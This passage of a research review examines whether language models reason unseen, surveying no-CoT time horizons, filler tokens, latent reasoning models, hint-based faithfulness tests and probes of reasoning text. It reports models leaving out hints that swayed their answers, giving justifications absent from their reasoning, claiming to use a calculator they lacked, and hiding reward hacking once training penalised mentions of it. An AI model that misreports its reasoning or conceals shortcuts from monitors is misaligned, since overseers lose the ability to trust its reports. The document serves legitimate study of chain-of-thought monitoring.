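Across all the models, the time horizon doubled every 373 days, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 167 to 691 days. The trend stayed roughly the same when Ward and colleagues used only the questions with measured human times, so Claude's estimates don't seem to have created it. Earlier research had found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models may reason in writing. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and the researchers attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning.

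The horizon could overstate how well models reason, because some questions test recall of facts. It could also understate what models can do, because models trained to reason first rarely have to answer immediately. Ward and colleagues think the equivalent of three minutes of human reasoning might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or which of several visible options to take, but probably not to make complicated long-term plans.

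An earlier study projected a no-CoT time horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably exceeds this. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* applies 37 of the same benchmarks to the model and estimates a likely horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour.

The estimate is uncertain because the questions were too easy for Astra. It got at least 98% right on ten of the benchmarks, and a curve fitted to the short-answer questions gave an implausible horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. A reader objected that the result depended mostly on this assumption, and the researchers agreed that the method is a serious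 limitation. If they require 80% accuracy instead of 50%, the horizon is about a minute and a half with the imaginary tasks included.

A separate measurement supports the higher range. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on mathematics alone and found a horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also saw the improvement on tasks that require an immediate numerical answer, where the model cannot put its reasoning elsewhere in its output.

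The cause of such a large jump is unclear. Redwood Research considers the public evidence consistent with an architectural change that gave Astra more depth. OpenAI found that Astra's ability to work without written reasoning grew along with its ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the growth in control.

### An uneven ability

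Averages over many benchmarks hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly without writing any reasoning.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

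Astra made no mistakes on the lookup task, which takes up to ten steps. But it failed most of the KenKen puzzles, in which a player fills a small grid so that no number repeats in a row or column and each marked group of squares gives a stated result. Its horizon was about 15 seconds of human time on KenKen alone, and over two hours on a test of spotting sabotage in another model's actions.

The contrast may arise because each lookup determines the next, so the model never has to choose between alternatives. In KenKen and sudoku, a number has to satisfy several conditions at once, and people often try one, see what follows, and go back if it doesn't work. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't fit every row, since chess puzzles can also require a player to consider alternatives.

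The Tower of London is the ball-moving puzzle that Hesslow used to explain how one imagined move prompts the next. A person who solves it mentally seems to need a rollout, and Astra gives the right answer 70% of the time without writing down any moves. It might be rolling out the moves in its activations, or it might have learned to judge a position from how many balls are out of place. Its horizon on this puzzle is only about 20 seconds, which fits a short rollout and a rule of thumb equally well. We can't tell which it is using from its answers alone, just as we couldn't tell from the five-square agent's moves.

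All these measurements show how much reasoning a model could do unseen, not how much it does, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge about their own. A model with a horizon of many minutes has room for a covert rollout, so the absence of written steps is no reason to think it didn't perform one. But the model could equally use that capacity to recall facts, recognise patterns, or make unspoken inferences like the one from webs to spiders to legs.

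### Does meaningless text help?

A model might work out more without writing it down if it had more tokens to process before answering, even if those tokens were meaningless. Researchers test this by placing filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so it carries no information about any particular one.

Filler gives a model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen the chain of operations as written reasoning does. A model that writes "42" can use the 42 as an input to its next pass, whereas after a filler token the next input is just more filler, whatever the model worked out at that position. In principle, then, filler should help most when a problem splits into independent parts.

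Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested filler on 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, working out expressions with five to seven nested operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code. The models had to answer immediately, with or without filler, usually after seeing ten solved examples. The researchers reported improvements of up to 13 percentage points with filler. With a count to 100 as filler, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic.

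Other models, including GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B, gained nothing from the same filler. An apparent 30-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6 is unreliable because the model often wrote out its reasoning despite the instructions, and discarding those answers may have left an easier set of problems.

The kind of filler mattered too, although all 17 kinds were irrelevant to the task. When Qwen3-235B had to count variables, a list of animals helped it much more than Fibonacci numbers did, and Baherwani and colleagues used this difference to investigate the mechanism. They patched activations from a run with animals into a run with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time and at all the filler positions. In the lowest third of the model's 94 layers, the patch recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy. The effect then declined, and from layer 70 upward it was slightly negative. Patching only a single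 filler position did not help.

Patching unsurprisingly works at the very bottom, because there it amounts to replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animals in the prompt. The decline is more informative, because by layer 70 the patch comes too late, which suggests the filler has already affected the answer. The researchers add that the early activations might only steer later computation without containing any intermediate results.

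They also trained probes to predict the correct answer from the average activation over the filler. At layer 75, the probes were right 70% of the time with animals and about 55% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing. So information about the answer builds up at the filler positions, and more builds up with animals, the filler that helps more. As with other probes, this doesn't show that the model uses the information.

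An attention experiment casts doubt on the idea that the model works on the problem at the filler positions. On multiplication without solved examples, counting filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when the researchers blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, so the model could not have been multiplying the numbers at those positions. The filler may instead have raised accuracy by changing how the model distributed its attention or where in the text the answer came.

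Filler can also change how a model answers. With ten solved examples, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of the multiplications right, but adding a list of animals reduced this to zero because the model wrote at length instead of giving a short answer. Since this drop had nothing to do with calculation, filler might also improve accuracy for unrelated reasons.

The results for Opus 4.5 fit hidden computation better. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised its multiplication score from 71.8% to 80.7%, while repeating it before the question raised the score only to 73.4%. A transformer can't look ahead in the text, so it can work on the question only during filler that comes after it. But moving the filler also changes the distance between question and answer, and researchers outside Anthropic can't block attention inside Opus as they can in an open model.

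Baherwani and colleagues report that filler also helped Opus 4.5 meet a simple secondary goal without losing accuracy on its main task. Training Qwen3-235B to use filler produced no advantage that lasted into later tests, but it did increase the variety of the model's answers over repeated attempts. The researchers speculate that the model might search internally, exploring several candidate answers within a single forward pass, but they have no direct evidence that it represents more than one candidate at a time.

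Filler tokens also help Astra. It solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems without filler, and 500 counting tokens added about 12 percentage points, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. But on a set of numerical questions about scheming, ten filler tokens lowered its accuracy by 14 points.

### Models that reason in hidden states

Some researchers remove the need for text altogether. A latent reasoning model passes a hidden state, in place of a word, from one reasoning step to the next. If $x_{t+1}$ is the input at the next position, $E$ turns a token into a vector, and $h_{L,t}$ is the residual stream after the last layer, the two methods are

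$$\text{written: } x_{t+1} = E(\text{token}_t) \qquad\qquad \text{latent: } x_{t+1} = h_{L,t}$$

The hidden state keeps everything the last layer computed, including what is lost when the model picks one token from a fixed vocabulary. Unlike filler tokens, steps that feed this state into the next pass also lengthen the chain of operations, because each pass starts from the result of the one before.

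Coconut, developed at Meta, and CODI are two much-studied models that reason in hidden steps instead of text. Coconut starts as a model that reasons in text, and training gradually replaces all its written steps with hidden ones. CODI learns alongside a model that reasons in text and has to match that model's hidden state at a key token. CODI also passes each of its own hidden states through a small extra network before using it as input. Both models usually take a fixed number of hidden steps, often six, before writing an answer.

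One claim about such models is that they can explore several branches at once. Suppose a puzzle says that Tom is a baker and a sailor, that every baker is an early riser, that every sailor is a traveller, and gives many more rules like these. It then asks whether Tom is a musician or a poet. Someone reasoning in words has to follow one branch first and may have to come back for the other. A hidden state could represent "baker" and "sailor" together, then everything that follows from either.

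There is some support for this. Theorists have shown that latent reasoning models can search a network of connections in this way, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, explain. Coconut's developers also found that its hidden states gave weight to several possible answers at first and to fewer later on. But this finding came from a few case studies, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested the models more widely. They trained versions of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, to reason in four different ways:

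| Version | Arithmetic word problems | Category puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 16.8% | 76.0% |
| Reasons in text | 41.6% | 74.2% |
| Coconut | 33.1% | 98.0% |
| CODI | 42.2% | 81.6% |

Coconut's advantage on category puzzles like the one about Tom probably comes from its training, which may have taught the network to solve them in its ordinary layers. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the hidden reasoning short, the latent models often gave the same answers to these puzzles with no hidden steps at all, so a parallel search over six steps can't explain the result.

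The models used the hidden steps more on the arithmetic problems. In one problem, someone spends 10 minutes on each of three crosswords and 5 minutes on each of eight sudokus, and the model must find the total time. The expected working is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each hidden state into its most likely tokens and searched them for the numbers in the working. When a model's answer was right, they recovered the expected working 71% to 93% of the time, counting numbers that already appeared in the question. When the answer was wrong, they recovered it only 24% to 36% of the time.

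On problems the models solved, their hidden steps seem to have been much the same as those a person would write down. However, the method can find only the steps that the researchers already expect, and it doesn't show that each number helped to produce the next.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, replaced one hidden step at a time with zeros and let the model continue from there. On arithmetic problems, this changed 10% to 20% of answers or more for several of the models, and some steps mattered much more than others. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10% of answers. As with any ablation, a low rate doesn't prove that the model wasn't using a step.

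The researchers changed one step and measured how much the model's predictions shifted at each later step. In models that reasoned in text, each step mainly influenced the one right after it. In the latent models, the influence often skipped the steps in between, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early step to the last. The third test for a rollout requires a chain in which each state produces the next, so the hidden steps can't be read simply as that kind of chain.

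Li and colleagues also found that the models' outputs began to favour an answer before their hidden states had settled on one, so the models may keep representing rival answers for some time. This is compatible with exploring several branches, but also with simple uncertainty, because a model can give some weight to two answers without having worked out where either leads.

These tasks all involve sums, categories or general knowledge, so even a complete chain of hidden steps would be an unspoken inference, with no step that predicts the result of an action. A latent reasoning model trained on a puzzle like Sokoban would allow a better test. Researchers could overwrite the hidden step for one simulated push and check whether the later steps and the resulting move changed to match.

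## Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Most language models still reason in text rather than in hidden states, and people, including researchers, often read that text to find out why a model gave its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. In 217 of them, the central claims depended on the text reflecting the model's internal computation.

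Some tests of that assumption need no access to the model's internals. Researchers change the prompt or the written reasoning and see how this affects the answer.

### Hints and edits

In a hint test, a model answers a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a cue that points to one option, usually a wrong one. If the model switches to that option, the cue probably caused the switch, and researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the cue.

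Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they gave models a prompt in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models never mentioned the ordering in their explanations and instead gave detailed reasons for whichever answer they had chosen.

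In an edit test, researchers keep the question the same, change the reasoning, and have the model answer from the changed text. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes, paraphrasing it, or replacing it with dots. If the answer stays the same without the last few steps, the model didn't need to write them. If it stays the same after a mistake is inserted, the model probably wasn't relying on that line. If it changes after a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, it may have depended on something in the wording that a reader would miss. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others, as Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me*.

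Suppose a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 13 cm and answers 30 cm. Researchers could change the 13 to 16 and let the model continue from there. A model that relied on its text would answer 33. If it still answered 30, it must have got the 13 from somewhere else, perhaps by recomputing it or remembering a familiar triangle. Arcuschin and colleagues documented similar corrections in unedited reasoning, where a model wrote a wrong intermediate result and later used the right one without comment.

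Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a faithful explanation: each step matters to the conclusion, the conclusion really depends on the steps, the text includes every critical cause, and the reasoning is sound. Edit tests mostly address the first two and hint tests mostly address the third, so a model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

### How to compute a faithfulness rate

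Suppose a model answers 100 questions twice, first as written and then with an added line saying that a Stanford professor thinks a particular wrong option is correct.

| Result of adding the hint | Questions |
|---|---|
| The answer stays the same | 62 |
| The answer changes, but not to the hinted option | 8 |
| The answer changes to the hinted option, and the reasoning mentions the professor | 12 |
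| The answer changes to the hinted option, and the reasoning doesn't mention the professor | 18 |

The faithfulness rate uses only the cases in which the hint seems to have worked:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced and acknowledged}}{\text{influenced}} = \frac{12}{12 + 18} = 40\%$$

The rate doesn't show how often hints influence the model. A model that followed the hint only once in 100 questions, and didn't mention it that time, would score zero. Some of the 18 unacknowledged switches might also have nothing to do with the professor, since almost any change to a prompt can alter a close decision. The rate would count those switches as unfaithful even though the professor had no influence for the model to mention.

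### Results for reasoning models

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added six types of hint to questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity.

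Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models from nine families, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. Young left one hint out of the main results because it moved the target option to position A without adding any text.

One grader, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched the reasoning for keywords such as "professor" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. If it found none, a panel of three language models decided whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

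| What the hint said about the target option | Cases where the answer changed to match | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is correct | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt give it as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
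| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found it by unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude judged that the models acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of 10,276 cases, or 69.7%. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had little to do with the rate. QwQ-32B acknowledged the hint in 56.3% of cases and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think in 81.0%, though both have 32 billion weights. In the DeepSeek and Qwen families, the newer model acknowledged the hint more often than the older one.

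Young suggests that models may have learned to flag cheating but not to mention deferring to an expert or to their own earlier answer. Young didn't test this explanation. The wording of the hints may also have mattered, because the one about unauthorised access included an explicit instruction to use the information.

DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate in this study was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a more generous standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the model, the hint and the grader.

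Whether a model acknowledges a hint can also depend on whether the hint is right. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A helpful hint points to the answer correct reasoning would reach anyway, so the model may have had less reason to mention it.

### How much the rate depends on the grader

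Young's two graders disagreed most about the hint that a professor favours an answer. A model might write that the professor favours C, then give a seemingly independent argument for C. The keyword search would count this as an acknowledgement, but a judge asked whether the argument depended on the professor could reasonably say no. Young reports that for this type of hint, agreement between some grading methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

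In the published figures, the models' relative rankings change considerably between the two graders, although Young says they remain stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh under Claude, with 68.3%, and first under the other grader, with 98.9%. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth. There were no human labels to show which grader was more accurate.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, compared their grader, the open model gpt-oss-20b, with human labels. The two agreed 80% of the time, but only 36% of the acknowledgements the grader reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. When acknowledgements are rare, a grader can miss most of them and still agree with people in most cases. For example, all three figures would fit a set of 100 cases in which 16 acknowledged the hint and the grader found 5 of them but wrongly flagged 9 others.

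### Reasoning text and final answers

Many reasoning models produce two texts, a long chain of thought and a short answer for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a second study of the same 12 models, Young (2026) searched each text separately for keywords related to the hint in the 10,506 cases where the model gave the hinted answer.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
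|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Reasoning doesn't mention it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

People who read only the final answers would therefore miss most of the hints that the reasoning mentions. The gap between reasoning and answers varied greatly by model. The reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained a keyword in 93.0% of cases, but its answers never did. For Qwen3.5-27B, the reasoning mentioned the hint and the answer left it out in only 19.6% of cases.

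Much of this gap arises because the models often gave just a letter as their final answer, which left no room to mention anything else. The keywords also included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear by chance in reasoning thousands of tokens long. The table therefore shows that reasoning text contains more information than final answers do, but it doesn't show that models hid the hint in 55.4% of cases.

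In some cases the final answer was misleading. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included the point that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported option B. But the model chose the hinted option D, that these patients were less likely to get mineral deposits on their catheters. Its answer justified this by stating that diabetes dilutes the urine, an argument that Young says was nowhere in the reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B once wrote in its reasoning that it would not say D was false, to avoid causing confusion.

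### Is an omission a falsehood?

Zaman and Srivastava wrote their paper partly in reply to an earlier version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A transformer combines many influences at once, and a short text can't list them all. The steps it does include may still have helped produce the answer.

To test this, Zaman and Srivastava gave three small open models questions that require combining several facts. The hints attributed the suggested answer to a professor, included it in metadata, or marked it with black squares. For every combination of model, hint and question set, a hint test classified at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. They then examined the "unfaithful" cases in other ways.

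One study first replaced the models' reasoning with three dots. This changed over 20% of the answers in many settings, and about 60% in one, so the reasoning had affected those answers. The study also changed the models' weights to make them unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the testable chains contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. This standard is lenient, because a chain needs only one such step to pass.

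Next, they generated up to 128 responses to each hinted question and asked how likely it was that at least one of $k$ responses would mention the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses that gave the hinted answer, and $c$ is the number of those that mentioned the hint. Each model's score is the average over questions. With the professor's hint, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 90% at 16 responses, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. With the other two hints, extra responses made little difference.

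Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the hint shapes the reasoning every time but the model only sometimes mentions it. However, the score rises with $k$ whenever the model mentions the hint occasionally. If 2 of 20 responses mention it, the score is 10% for one response and 76% for ten, and someone who reads a single response would still see no mention of the hint 90% of the time. A flat line for metadata could just mean that the model almost never mentions metadata.

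Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. It can act directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer:

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

In these formulas, $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, $x$ is the question without the hint, and $x_h$ is the question with the hint. The original reasoning is $c$, and $c_h$ is the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint but without mentioning it. Suppose the hinted answer starts at 10%. If adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning raises it to 25%, the direct effect is 15 percentage points. If using the new reasoning without the hint raises it from 10% to 50%, the indirect effect is 40 percentage points.

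With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning written after the hint made the hinted answer more likely even when the professor was no longer in the prompt, so it was more than a justification added after the model had decided. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect for metadata hints and usually smaller for black squares. In the larger Qwen-3-32B, the reasoning written after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

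These results show that reasoning can help cause an answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. But it can still mislead the reader. Someone who read the new reasoning would find an argument for C and no sign that a professor's opinion had led the model to make it. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that leaving out the hint doesn't prove reasoning is unfaithful, not that all reasoning is faithful.

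In the 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought doesn't have to describe every internal computation. If a model reaches a correct answer using a memorised pattern it doesn't mention, they call its text "lossy, not false". But if a hint changed the answer, they count the hint as a critical cause, so a text that credits the answer entirely to other reasons misdescribes the decision. This is the better standard for a reader who wants to know why the model chose C, but the omission of a hint doesn't show whether a particular written step contributed to the answer.

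### Reasoning that a task requires

If a hint gives the answer, a model can use it without writing out any reasoning. Hint tests therefore study influences that are especially easy to leave out of the written reasoning. But if a model can't do a long calculation without writing, the text has to carry some of the intermediate results.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, explain why some tasks should require this. They define reasoning as a search in which the result of each step determines what to do next and when to stop:

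$$s_1 = f_1(x), \quad s_2 = f_2(s_1), \quad \ldots, \quad s_k = f_k(s_{k-1})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, each $s$ is an intermediate result, and the number of steps $k$ depends on the problem. A hard problem can need more steps than fit into one forward pass. Theorists have shown that an idealised transformer can carry out any $t$-step computation if it can write $t$ tokens.

Young notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a model's reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful in other respects. A model might not mention the professor's opinion but still have to write out a plan too long to work out silently. People monitoring a model for dangerous plans might therefore learn a lot from its reasoning even if it scored low on hint tests.

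Edit tests can help identify tasks that are too long for a forward pass. If replacing the reasoning with dots leaves a model's accuracy unchanged, the model didn't need the text. If its accuracy falls sharply, the text was probably necessary, although the dots may also have confused the model. On the questions that Zaman and Srivastava used, the answers often stayed the same when dots replaced the reasoning, so their results provide little evidence about these longer tasks.

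This argument has limits. Models can now do more without writing, as the results for GPT-6 Astra show, so a task that requires written steps today may not require them later. People may also be unable to follow the necessary text, since Roger and Greenblatt showed in 2023 that models can hide reasoning in ordinary-looking text. And a model may have to write out how it will reach a goal but not why it chose that goal. For example, an agent planning a complicated series of payments might need to write down the amounts but not why it picked the recipient.

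### When training penalises what a model writes

Training can also change what a model mentions. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers might penalise a model whenever its reasoning discusses such a shortcut.

In October 2026, Google published an estimate of what training on written reasoning can do in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. Vincent Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google analysed an existing small training run that wasn't part of any production model.

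During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Someone monitoring only those words would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This makes it unlikely that the model would have stopped discussing them anyway. Google interprets the comparison as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The evidence comes from one small run, and the size of the effect could differ in other models. Vincent Cheng points out that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write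 in their reasoning.

Models can also leave shortcuts out of their written reasoning without such a penalty. Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Turpin and colleagues have since trained models to report their reward hacking. Zaman and Srivastava doubt that the results would carry over to new situations, because the tests closely resembled the training examples. A model could likewise score well on hint tests only because it has learned to mention hints.

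### What an omission leaves open

When a model follows a hint without mentioning it, its written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. The hint may have had this influence without any covert simulation. Suppose a prompt says that the automated grader expects C, and the model switches from B to C. The letter in the hint might have directly raised the score for C, much as the sight of food triggers a reflex in the five-square agent. The model might have inferred that a grader's key is usually right. Or it might have predicted that the grader would reject B and accept C, and chosen C for that reason.

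Only the third process predicts the outcome of an action, and that prediction is a single step. All three could produce the same switch and the same written argument for C, so the 11.8% of cases in which neither text mentioned the hint are not evidence of covert simulation. Acknowledging the hint does not rule out covert simulation either, because a model can write that the grader expects C and still silently predict the result of each answer.

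When an agent writes out a prediction, however, an edit test can show whether the prediction affects its choice. In the Qwen team's mailing-list example, the trained agent wrote that Postfix would reject messages before it consulted the routing rule, and then chose a different fix. Researchers could change that sentence to say that Postfix would accept the messages, let the agent continue, and see whether it went back to the routing rule. If it did, the written prediction would pass the fourth test for a rollout. If it still chose the same fix, it might have predicted the rejection internally or remembered from training that this fix works. The text would be the same in both cases, so researchers would have to look at the agent's activations to tell them apart.

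## Does written reasoning follow the network's internal states?

Researchers can check a model's account of its reasoning against the activations from the same run. In two cases that Lindsey and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the account didn't match the activations.

### Two accounts of a calculation

When asked for 36 + 59 in one word, Haiku answered 95. When asked how it got this, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

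The circuit used a different method, with two parallel routes. One estimated the rough size of the sum and led to a feature for "near 92". The other handled only the last digits, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes picked out 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The last-digit feature was also active when Haiku had to predict the year of a journal citation. The volume number was 36 and the year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the same addition gave 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year became 1998, so the feature helps cause the last digit. The researchers also traced the circuit for the conversation in which Haiku explained its answer and found the same features, so Haiku hadn't switched to the school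 method there.

Haiku gave this explanation after the answer, so it wasn't a chain of thought and the answer could not have depended on it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to add through a separate process, so nothing in training required its explanation to match its method.

In the second case, the misleading text came before the answer. Haiku had to find cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user wrote in the prompt that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku gave a cosine of about 0.8, then multiplied it by 5.

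Haiku's written reasoning starts with the cosine and ends at 4, but its circuit worked backward from the suggested 4 to a value for the cosine. The suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 activated features for dividing by 5, which produced the value 0.8. Inhibiting these features moved Haiku's response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning ended at the new one.

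The same test on an easier problem gave the opposite result. Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the circuit showed it computing the square root of 64. It reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. A third version used the hard cosine problem with no suggested answer. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The circuit showed no sign of a real calculation, though the method could have missed one.

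These are a few chosen examples, and the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find. The circuits also don't explain why Haiku attended to the suggestion. But in the cosine case, the circuit shows how the suggestion entered the working, while a hint test would show only that it had changed the answer.

Haiku started from a result and derived a step that was supposed to lead to it, much as the Sokoban network extends a route backward from a target. This inference was unspoken and guided by a goal, but it wasn't a rollout, because Haiku didn't try possible cosines to see where each would lead.

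### When the answer is ready early

A model can also write out a long deliberation when it could already have given the answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They stopped each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the model's eventual answer to a multiple-choice question in three ways:

- A probe read the activations up to that point.
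- The model itself had to answer at once, without finishing its reasoning.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer it had settled on, if any.

The probe had to combine information from many tokens to be accurate. Probes that read a single token were right at most 31.85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best probe that pooled activations across the text averaged 87.98% accuracy over all points in the reasoning, according to Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by the company where most of the researchers work.

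That figure is for MMLU, where most questions test knowledge. On these, the probe and the forced answers were already accurate when the reasoning began, while the reader of the text reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the accuracy of the probe and of the text reader rose as the reasoning went on. The difference between the two rates is close to zero if the text reveals the answer as quickly as the activations do. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions its text tracked the activations less closely than DeepSeek-R1's did.

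One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. Before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything, the probe gave one option a probability of over 90%. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. On a question about Python, however, the probe's top answer was one that fitted Python 2 until the 38th step. At that step the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's top answer changed to another option.

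An accurate probe makes it possible to stop the reasoning early and use the probe's prediction as the answer. The researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning once the probe's confidence reached 95%.

| | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text saved on MMLU | 61% | 68% |
| Text saved on GPQA-Diamond | 26% | 33% |
| Share of original accuracy kept on MMLU | 95% | 97% |
| Share of original accuracy kept on GPQA-Diamond | 98% | 101% |

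About two thirds of DeepSeek-R1's text on MMLU made little difference to its score. Boppana and colleagues call such text "performative", though Goodfire says the word isn't meant to imply deception. Training rewards correct answers whether or not the text shows when the model reached them.

An early answer is not evidence of covert simulation, because the probe and the forced answers show only which option the model favours, not how it got there. A model that had silently worked through the consequences of every option would give the same result as one that had recalled a fact. Recall is the more likely explanation on MMLU, because the early answers appear mainly on questions that call for it. Results from a smaller model also suggest recall. On the same questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of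 the reasoning, presumably because a small model has memorised fewer facts.

The results on GPQA-Diamond are some evidence that the model hadn't finished working out the answer before writing. A probe can miss information that a model uses, but the model's forced answers also began near chance. If it had already worked out the answer, it should have been able to give it.

### Which written steps change the outcome?

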